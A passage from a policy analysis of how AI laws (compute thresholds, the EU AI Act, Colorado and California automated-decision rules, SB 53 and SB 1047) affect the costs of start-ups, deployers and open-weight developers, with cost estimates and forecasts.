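Developers' disclosures suggest that the formula is about right. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic as indicating that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the formula gives $47 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model, which it priced at $2 each, or $5.6 million in total. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, for which the formula gives $4.6 million.

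These sums are far smaller than The Future Society's investment figures, which include the full price of the hardware. The group estimates that compliance would cost about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations. For a start-up that rents its chips, that would add about 7.5 per cent to the $14 million cost of the final training run. The start-up also pays for staff, data, experiments and failed runs. If those costs bring its total spending to three times the rental bill, compliance would add about 2.5 per cent.

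A start-up can enter the EU's upper tier with a training run that one ordinary funding round could pay for, and compliance costs would be noticeable but not prohibitive. Renting enough computing power to reach the EU's basic tier costs only about $139,000. A run at California's threshold costs $139 million, so compliance costs of $1.5 million would add about 1 per cent.

The cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold falls as chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a forecast in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if chip rents stayed the same, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $3 million after three years. Newer chips usually rent for more, so the cost would fall more slowly.

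### How a fixed line takes in more models

In 2023 only the most advanced models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its central scenario that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth of the largest run after about 18 months and a hundredth after three years, and developers well behind the leaders would then cross it.

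Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would do so. They expected the computing power available for all AI work to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

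Epoch AI instead started from the largest training run. It projected how much developers would invest in that run, how much computing the money would buy and how long training would last, then estimated how many other models would use nearly as much computing.

| Forecast | What it counts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
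| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | Models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2025–2028 | 6 | 14–16 | 35 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90 per cent confidence interval, while Epoch AI's come from separate scenarios. In the lowest scenario for 2030, investment levels off and about three models a year come near the size of the largest training run. In the highest, a single computing cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models come near the size of the largest run.

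The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but it considered only 156 of them notable. The forecasts are therefore more likely to be too low for thresholds far below the frontier, such as the EU's basic tier.

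The number of models forecast to exceed a threshold can also differ from the number that a law covers. The number covered could be lower because, as Kumar and Manning point out, some developers will release their models only in China, and the AI Act may not cover certain image and video generators. It could also be higher, because the EU may treat a company that substantially modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new one. Epoch AI counts a model and the versions later built on it as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

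### From models to companies

The GDPR comparison depends on how many companies a law binds, and neither forecast gives that number. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. OpenAI trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half of the list.

If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same, the 165 models above 10^25 FLOP in Kumar and Manning's central forecast would come from about 60 companies. But if each of the original 12 developers trained three more such models a year, they alone would have nearly 160 by the end of 2028. The forecast is therefore consistent with either a large increase in the number of regulated companies or almost none.

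The 12 developers were also not typical start-ups. They included the chipmaker Nvidia, the Chinese technology companies Huawei and ByteDance, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Three young, independent companies, Inflection, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, were the most like the small firms in the GDPR studies. If a compute threshold covered 60 companies, many would probably resemble these three, and the evidence on small firms would become more relevant.

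The states' revenue condition keeps companies with too little revenue out of the upper tier. Sixty developers could cross 10^26 operations while only a handful needed a safety framework or an audit. The EU has no revenue condition, so its full duties could apply to all sixty.

### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold can also miss models that are as capable as those above it. Epoch AI estimates that nearly all the leading models of 2024 and early 2025 were below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labelled its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

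DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests but was below the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 training operations. DeepSeek built it on V3, whose training had used about a third of that amount, and the further training added comparatively little. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini, were probably below the threshold too.

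Better training methods make such cases more likely by reducing the number of operations needed for a given level of ability. So does training a small model on a large one's outputs. The AI Act's recitals partly address this by counting the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, but that helps only if the regulator can find out how the developer obtained its data.

Models below the threshold don't add to the burden on small developers, so they don't support the comparison with the GDPR. But they weaken the law's protection against catastrophe, and if a legislature responds by lowering the threshold, the law will cover smaller companies. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would reduce the cost of renting enough compute to reach it from about $139 million to $14 million. An American proposal to use the lower figure led to an argument over this in late 2026.

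### The dispute over a federal line

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer only if both of these conditions were true:

- the developer's models require more than 10^25 operations to train; and
- the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

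In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. The text never mentions Anthropic, but the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino describing the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language.

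The draft differs from the framework on who is covered. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft has two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, or has started to, is a frontier developer whatever their revenue. Only those who also meet a $500 million revenue test are in the upper tier. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days.

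David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote on 17 October that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks said that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

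Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier, and the forecasts support his expectation that many more models will cross it. His claim about most of Silicon Valley is much harder to support. Most start-ups there have never trained a large model, and even the high forecast of 306 models by the end of 2028 covers the whole world and includes more than one model from many developers.

The claim would be more plausible if the draft also covered companies that adapt large models made by others, and it arguably does. Its definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together, so a start-up that downloads a model above the threshold and trains it a little further could be treated as having trained a frontier model. Careful drafting could rule out this reading and remove the most serious threat to start-ups in the text.

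Whether the objection holds for a start-up that trains its own model depends on what the lower tier requires. Rijo describes safety plans and payments to outside experts as obligations of the biggest laboratories, which suggests that smaller developers would have lighter duties. If those duties cost $28,000, the lowest estimate for one of the earlier American proposals, they would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $14 million training run. A full compliance programme costing $1.5 million would add 11 per cent.

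Anthropic has publicly taken the position that start-ups should be exempt. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, describes rules that apply "only" to developers that meet the compute condition and one of the two financial conditions. Under those rules, a company that spends $14 million on a run and has $5 million in revenue would have no duties. The draft's lower tier is hard to reconcile with the framework, so Sacks's criticism is fair on this point.

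Cimino agreed in reply that the draft needed improvement and discussed its treatment of state law, the power to block models and the definition of catastrophic harm. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws. That change would not affect how large a company must be for the bill to cover it.

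Before the draft leaked, Amodei had answered the broader charge that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors. In August he wrote that whether regulation helps large companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", as Fortune (2026) reports. He added that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had said in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder.

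Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Anthropic already does much of what its own proposal would require of it. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, argues that companies already at the frontier would adapt at the lowest cost, while newcomers would have to build safety teams and reporting systems when they crossed the threshold. Almost any threshold has this effect, but it matters for competition only if the cost is large for a company with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and the published estimates suggest it is not.

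Huxiu estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet the framework's conditions. That count is probably too low, because Nvidia has trained a model using what Epoch AI estimates was 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and it spends many times $1 billion a year on research, mostly related to AI. Even if the true number is eight or ten, the framework would bind very few companies.

Many safety advocates instead attacked the draft as too weak. Stanciuc quotes several who preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A newcomer would then pay less for its evaluation, but its customers and the government would learn less from it.

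### Ways to revise a threshold

A legislature can keep a compute threshold near the frontier by tying it to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would then qualify, and that the number would stay fairly stable through 2028. By Sacks's figure for today's leading models, this threshold would now be 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

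With a threshold of this kind, a developer might not know whether the law applies to its next model, because the answer depends on a competitor's training run that may be secret. An existing model would also leave the law's scope as soon as somebody trained a much larger one, even though it would remain just as capable of helping with a weapon. A fixed schedule, such as multiplying the threshold by four every January, would solve the secrecy problem, but the threshold would be wrong whenever growth in computing power sped up or slowed down.

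Regular review is more flexible than a formula because a reviewer can respond to evidence that the formula leaves out, but start-ups and their investors have to guess what the reviewer will decide. Anthropic's framework asks an agency to reconsider the criteria at least once a year. The European Commission can already raise or lower its compute threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

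Financial conditions protect small companies more directly, since a company's revenue doesn't rise just because computing gets cheaper. Their effect depends heavily on how a law defines them. The table applies three sets of rules to four invented developers, all of which offer their models in the relevant market.

| Developer | Full duties under the state laws | Upper tier of the EU's AI Act | Anthropic's June framework |
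|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model of just over 10^25 operations, $5 million in revenue and $40 million in AI research spending | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratory with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, $40 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI research spending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carmaker's subsidiary with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, no sales and $300 million in AI research spending; the parent has $20 billion in revenue | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
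| AI company with a model of 5 × 10^25 operations and $600 million in AI revenue | No | Yes | Yes |

The framework's alternative test, based on research spending, covers a rich laboratory whose revenue is below the states' threshold. Because the framework counts AI revenue, it would also exempt a company like Aramco, whose income comes from oil, unless its AI spending passed $1 billion. But the framework doesn't mention affiliates, so a large company might avoid the duties by putting its model in a subsidiary with few sales and buying its research from another part of the group. The states' rule on affiliates would prevent this.

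Some proposals drop the compute threshold and regulate the company as a whole. Anthropic's proposal of July 2025 would have covered developers with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a general case for this approach the same year in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. A company-based rule would cover a leading developer's efficient models even if training each one took fewer than 10^25 operations. It would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, and a company near the spending threshold could avoid the rule by reclassifying some research as ordinary operating expenses.

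A law can also delay some duties after a firm crosses a threshold. France changed its rules in 2019 so that many duties apply only once a firm has stayed above a headcount threshold for five consecutive years. That gives a growing firm time to prepare and less reason to stop at 49 employees. Five years would be far too long for frontier AI, because at the recent rate the largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold in that time. Six months or a year might be enough for a new developer to write a framework and hire an auditor, with incident reports due from the start.

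Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do. Such a threshold would target the risk directly and cover efficient models that a compute threshold would miss. But developers would have to test their models to learn whether the law applied, and an outside evaluation could cost about €100,000 on The Future Society's figures, even for a fairly small model. Fixed costs like this made the GDPR hard on small firms. Lawmakers could spare most small firms the test by exempting models below a low compute threshold, and a government laboratory could test the remaining firms' models for free.

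## Businesses that deploy or build on other companies' models

Most small businesses that use AI have never trained a model. A kitchen shop, for example, pays a software company for its chatbot, and the software company pays a developer for the underlying model. An AI law can affect the shop indirectly, by raising the developer's costs, or directly, by regulating how the shop uses AI. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois affect it only indirectly. Laws on the use of AI in decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, regulate businesses like the shop directly, and some of them apply to firms of every size.

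### What a developer can add to its prices

The effect on prices depends on pass-through, the share of the developer's added cost that reaches its customers:

Price rise = pass-through × added compliance cost ÷ developer's revenue

Suppose a developer passes on the whole cost by raising every price by the same percentage, and the shop spends $200 a month on access to the developer's model.

| Developer's yearly compliance cost | Developer's revenue | Price rise | Extra cost to the shop per year |
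|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $500 million | 0.3% | $7.20 |
| $1.5 million | $60 billion | 0.0025% | $0.06 |
| $50 million | $500 million | 10% | $240 |
| $50 million | $60 billion | 0.083% | $2 |

The first two rows use roughly the highest published estimate for one model. The effect is even smaller if the shop buys its chatbot from a software company that spends 30 per cent of its revenue on model access, because a 0.3 per cent rise in the price of the model adds only 0.09 per cent to the software company's costs.

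Developers are also unlikely to pass these costs on in full, because most of the costs do not grow with the number of customers and so give developers no reason to raise their prices. The developer in the third row would also lose customers if it raised its prices by 10 per cent while the leaders barely changed theirs, so it would probably bear most of the cost itself.

By contrast, a duty that adds work to every query would give a developer good reason to raise its prices. For example, a law might require developers to screen each conversation with a second model, adding 1 per cent to the cost of serving every customer. If the developer passed on all of that cost, the shop would pay another $24 a year, over three times as much as in the first row. The state frontier laws do not require such screening, although a developer could promise it in its own framework.

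Frey and Presidente found that European technology companies passed GDPR costs on to business customers. This is weak evidence about SB 53, because many GDPR costs grow with the amount of data a supplier handles.

### Contract terms, usage limits and lost access

A developer can also respond to a law by restricting what its customers may do. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, excludes a general chat tool if its acceptable use policy forbids using it for important decisions about people and nobody markets, configures or intends it for that use. This gives developers a reason to add such a ban to their terms. A shop that ranked job applicants with the tool anyway would break its contract, and would probably still have to comply with the law, because it intended the tool for that purpose.

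The EU has created a similar incentive. When one company repurposes another's AI system for a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the original supplier normally has to provide documentation and technical access. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a supplier that has clearly ruled out such a change has no duty to help. A small company may then have to buy a more expensive product designed for the purpose, or do without one.

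Colorado also limits how the two sides can divide liability. A contract cannot make the shop pay for a large developer's discrimination, or the developer pay for the shop's. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says businesses must review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately because of this change. Both sides can still buy insurance. Courts must divide fault according to what each party did, so the shop has less reason than websites had under the GDPR to choose a supplier because of the supplier's legal department.

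Losing access to a model can cost a business far more than any likely price rise. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. A business that earned half its revenue from a service built on that model, and had no substitute, would have lost about 2.5 per cent of a year's revenue. The cause was an export control, and most customers could presumably switch to another model. Still, an order to withdraw a model is a bigger threat to a small company that depends on one supplier than the supplier's compliance costs are.

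### Documents that save deployers work

Some duties on developers reduce their customers' costs. Under Colorado's law, the developer of a tool for important decisions must tell each deployer the tool's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it, and its known limitations, and must provide instructions for monitoring the tool and reviewing its output. The developer must also tell deployers about updates likely to change how the tool performs.

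Suppose 1,000 small employers each needed 20 hours to work out a hiring tool's limitations, or 20,000 hours in total. If the developer could do the work in 500 hours and send them all the same document, the law would replace a fixed cost at each small firm with a single fixed cost at the developer, which can spread it over all its customers.

The EU's amended rules similarly require a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's builder on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs. This gives a start-up a legal basis for demanding documents from a large developer, but little bargaining power over their quality.

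SB 53's transparency reports help deployers less, because the risk assessments they summarise cover only catastrophic risks. The kitchen shop would not learn from the reports whether the model ranks women's applications lower than men's.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk category covers AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for a list of sensitive purposes. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Classification depends on the use, regardless of the computing power behind the model. A system on the list can fall outside the category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people, but its provider must document that judgement and register the system.

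Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A start-up that builds a CV-screening product on another company's model is a provider even though it hasn't trained a model itself. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of any data it uses for training and testing, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so a person can oversee it. It must also show that the system is accurate and secure, run a quality management system, and monitor the product after sale. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

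An employer that buys the product is a deployer and has far fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, watch for problems, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that use AI to assess people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. The employer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or changes the purpose of a general tool to a high-risk one.

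None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, but the July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made the burden "heavier than expected".

The same regulation extended relief for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized firms, and those somewhat larger, may use a simplified form for technical documentation. All small and medium-sized firms may now use a simpler quality management system, which was previously open only to the smallest. The Act also caps fines for these firms at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the figures are €15 million and 3 per cent, so a company with €1 million in turnover risks a fine of at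 most €30,000, compared with a maximum of €20 million under the GDPR.

The delay may favour established suppliers because the Act includes a grace period. A company that sells a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the company significantly changes the design, while a competitor that enters in 2028 has to comply from its first sale. The advantage will be brief for products that change every few months, but it could last for years where products change more slowly, as with medical equipment.

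The kitchen shop's chatbot is not high-risk. Since August 2026, its supplier has had to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The shop must take steps to help its staff understand AI. The EU weakened that duty in July, so firms no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and replaced it before it took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026 while a lawsuit continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending challenge by the AI company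 xAI could delay it.

The new law covers AI that "materially influences" decisions in seven fields: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. A deployer must post a notice that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained employee reconsider the decision. The deployer must keep records for three years.

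These duties apply to deployers of any size. The 2024 act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest requirements, the risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The new law has no such exemption, but it drops those requirements for everyone, as Davis Polk, another law firm, notes.

The law also leaves out advertising, product recommendations and the sorting of customer service requests, which do not count as important decisions, so the shop's chatbot is not covered. Hospitals, insurers and lenders that already follow certain other rules have full or partial exemptions. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 a firm usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the year and expected its work under the law to need less than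 half of one full-time employee.

A start-up that adapts a general AI system into a hiring tool and sells it is a developer under the law. The company that supplied the original system usually is not, unless it marketed that system for decisions such as hiring. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 extend duties to businesses like the start-up, which Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, calls "midstream developers".

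The rules were still an interim draft when the attorney general held a hearing on 26 October, ten weeks before the law was due to take effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that firms needed at least another 12 months. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise was not binding. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

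### California's rules on automated decisions

California also begins to regulate automated decisions on 1 January 2027, through rules under its general privacy law. The rules apply only to businesses that the law covers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, puts the law's revenue threshold at about $28 million a year. The law also covers a smaller business if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

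The rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement in a decision about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. They do not apply if a person who understands the tool's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Otherwise the business must tell people in advance how the tool works, give them access to information about its use, and generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer.

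The test for human involvement is easier for small employers to meet. A manager can read all of 40 applications, but a company with 40,000 would need a large team. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) suggests that firms may add a token human to a system just to avoid the EU's AI Act. California's conditions would make that harder because they require the reviewer to examine the evidence.

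Colorado may treat the careful manager differently. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a result consistent with it. If the manager reads every application and prefers the person the tool ranked first, the shop would need records to show that the review was independent. The legal uncertainty would therefore add a fixed cost.

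### What the cost estimates measure

Rinehart describes an economic assessment that California commissioned of its rules. It estimated that the privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and that each one using automated decisions would need 240 to 360 hours of programming in the first year, or $21,874 to $32,810 at $91.14 an hour. Later years would cost 15 to 30 per cent as much.

The economists estimated a total cost of $835 million for the first year. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses would be affected, so they averaged scenarios of 25, 50 and 100 per cent. At the midpoint cost of $27,342 per business, the total would be $358 million if a quarter were affected and $1.43 billion if all were. The hours are also uncertain, because the economists based them on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about other requirements. They assessed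 an earlier and broader draft, so the final rules should affect fewer businesses.

Even the higher figure is only 0.12 per cent of revenue for a business with $28 million, whereas it would be 3.3 per cent for one with $1 million. California's revenue threshold therefore removes most of the disadvantage for small firms, except those that qualify through the amount of data they trade. Rinehart points out that small firms often have to hire contractors. At the market rate he quotes, $395 an hour, 360 hours would cost $142,200, or 14 per cent of revenue for the business with $1 million.

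Colorado's law would apply to that business, but the California estimate probably overstates what the business would pay. A shop that buys a standard hiring tool doesn't need its own programmer for two months, because the supplier can build the notices once for all its customers. The shop would still have to train a reviewer, answer applicants and keep records.

The most quoted figure in Europe is that the AI Act adds 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. It comes from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the European Commission. They estimated that, for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, meeting the proposed requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy would cost about €29,000, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

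The researchers later stressed that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of this work. It does not measure what a deployer pays. It also excludes the quality management system, which the researchers separately estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The other popular figure, €400,000, is the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance.

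The 17 per cent and the €400,000 measure different things, although Yew and colleagues present them as equivalent. For €400,000 to be 17 per cent of a system's cost, the system would have to cost about €2.4 million. The €400,000 is a fixed cost for a company that has no quality management system, and it could easily keep a small start-up out of the market. The EU now allows small and medium-sized firms to use a simplified quality management system, which is therefore probably its most valuable concession to them, although nobody has measured how much it saves.

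The Commission's own 2021 assessment gave lower figures. For the same €170,000 system, it estimated compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and verification at €3,000 to €7,500, which together are 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost. It separately estimated that human oversight would cost the business using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in €1 million.

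All these European estimates predate ChatGPT. A start-up can now build a CV screener on a rented model for far less than €170,000. If it spent €30,000 and compliance still cost €29,000, the overhead would be 97 per cent. Some of the compliance work would shrink with the project, and the model's supplier might provide some of the documents, but the 17 per cent figure can't be used to work out how much the compliance cost would fall.

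### Where the GDPR comparison is strongest

The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law put duties directly on small firms, as the GDPR does. The claim that AI laws burden small companies therefore fits those laws much better than it fits SB 53.

| | GDPR | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Any size | Any size | Any size | Above about $28 million in revenue, or trading in data on a large scale |
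| What brings a firm in | Handling personal data | Supplying or using AI for a listed purpose or in certain products | AI that materially influences a decision in seven fields | AI that substantially replaces human judgement in five fields |
| Main relief for small firms | Limited exemption from record-keeping | Simplified documents and quality management; lower fines | None based on size | Exempt below the thresholds |
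| Start | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The fixed costs are similar in kind to those of the GDPR. An employer in Colorado needs a notice, a complaints procedure, someone trained to review decisions and a way to keep records, whether it rejects 20 applicants a year or 20,000. As under the GDPR, some variable costs may also be higher per applicant for small firms, which are more likely to write each explanation by hand.

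Legal uncertainty is another shared cause. In late 2026, a start-up selling hiring software in Colorado cannot be sure which of its customers' decisions the tool "materially influences", and a similar start-up in Europe is still waiting for technical standards. A large company can pay lawyers to prepare for several possible outcomes.

Colorado's interim rules could also push customers towards large suppliers. Crenshaw reports that deployers would have to name the sources of the personal data behind a decision, and that the rules presume they know where their suppliers obtained it. An employer that cannot trace a small supplier's data would have a reason to choose a bigger one with better records, much as websites did under the GDPR. The statute itself, however, requires these details only to the extent that the developer has provided them.

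The comparison is weaker on how many businesses the law reaches. An online shop can avoid Colorado's law by choosing employees without AI, but it cannot avoid the GDPR because it needs its customers' addresses to operate. Colorado's law therefore cannot cost a small employer more than the AI tool is worth to it, as long as the employer knows that the law applies. A start-up that sells the tool cannot avoid the law this way, and it loses a customer whenever an employer gives up AI hiring. Small companies that build products for regulated decisions are thus closer to the firms in the GDPR studies than small companies that only use such products.

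Evidence from small deployers is scarce because a survey in 2025 or 2026 could record only what they expected to spend on most of these duties. An exception is the EU's original requirement to ensure that staff understood AI, which had applied since February 2025. The July regulation cites data showing that this requirement added to the burden on smaller enterprises in particular, but gives no figures.

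Better evidence may come from the United States, where the Colorado and California rules both begin on 1 January 2027 but treat small firms differently. A researcher could compare how often small employers in the two states use AI in hiring before and after that date. If use fell in Colorado but not among California's exempt firms, Colorado's law would be the likely cause. Comparing larger employers, which both states cover, would help show whether something else had changed in Colorado's job market at the same time.

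## Open-weight developers and fine-tuners

A start-up that doesn't want to depend on a large developer's service can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of such a model gives up control of it on release, and so may be unable to perform a duty that costs another company very little.

Suppose a developer discovers a week after launch that its model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can block such requests the same day, search its logs for earlier ones and correct the model for every customer. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but people who already have copies can keep using them, and the developer has no record of what they ask. Anyone with modest computing power can also fine-tune a copy (train it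 on more data) until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Open-weight developers may also have little income to cover compliance costs. Other companies can host an open-weight model and sell access to it without having paid to train it, so its developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it.

| Duty | Developer that keeps the weights | Developer that has published them |
|---|---|---|
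| Publish a framework or report | Possible | Possible |
| Test before release | Possible | Possible, but must allow for later fine-tuning |
| Monitor misuse | Possible from its own logs | Possible only on its own service |
| Report incidents | Possible | Possible only if somebody tells it |
| Correct a flaw | One update reaches everyone | Users can keep the old version |
| Shut down or recall the model | Possible | Impossible for copies held by others |

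### SB 1047 and modified copies

California's vetoed SB 1047 caused the main dispute over these duties. An early version, as summarised by the legislation tracker Legiplex, required a developer to be able to shut a model down promptly unless the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. A developer that planned to publish weights would therefore have had to rule out hazardous capabilities that other people might later train into the model.

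The legislature narrowed the shutdown duty in SB 1047 before passing the bill. In the final text, recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the duty covers only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in August 2024 that a kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on open models. Under the final wording, that objection does not apply to any copy a programmer has downloaded.

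Li also argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model and should not have to answer for other people's misuse. The bill only partly addressed this objection. It still required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and barred it from releasing the model if such a risk remained. The developer also had to make derivatives' actions traceable as far as reasonably possible, which is very hard when people download the model anonymously.

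Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner took on the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That much computing costs about $42 million at the rental price used earlier, about $14 million per 10^25 operations. A company could therefore have spent $30 million on making a published model more dangerous without taking on those duties. *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill, emphasises that anyone who fine-tuned for less than $10 million had no duties. The bill spared small fine-tuners by leaving responsibility with the companies whose models they used, and those companies could have responded by publishing fewer models.

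The definition of a derivative also had a gap, because it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $14,000, even though the developer's tests had to consider such changes.

### What California requires now

SB 53 has no rule on derivative models and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier version would have had developers describe how they could shut down models under their control, but the enacted law's list of subjects, which Gluck sets out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, does not include this.

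Publishing weights counts as deployment because the statute's definition of deploying a frontier model, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes making it available for modification or copying. A developer above the compute threshold must therefore issue a transparency report for an open release, just as it would for a paid service.

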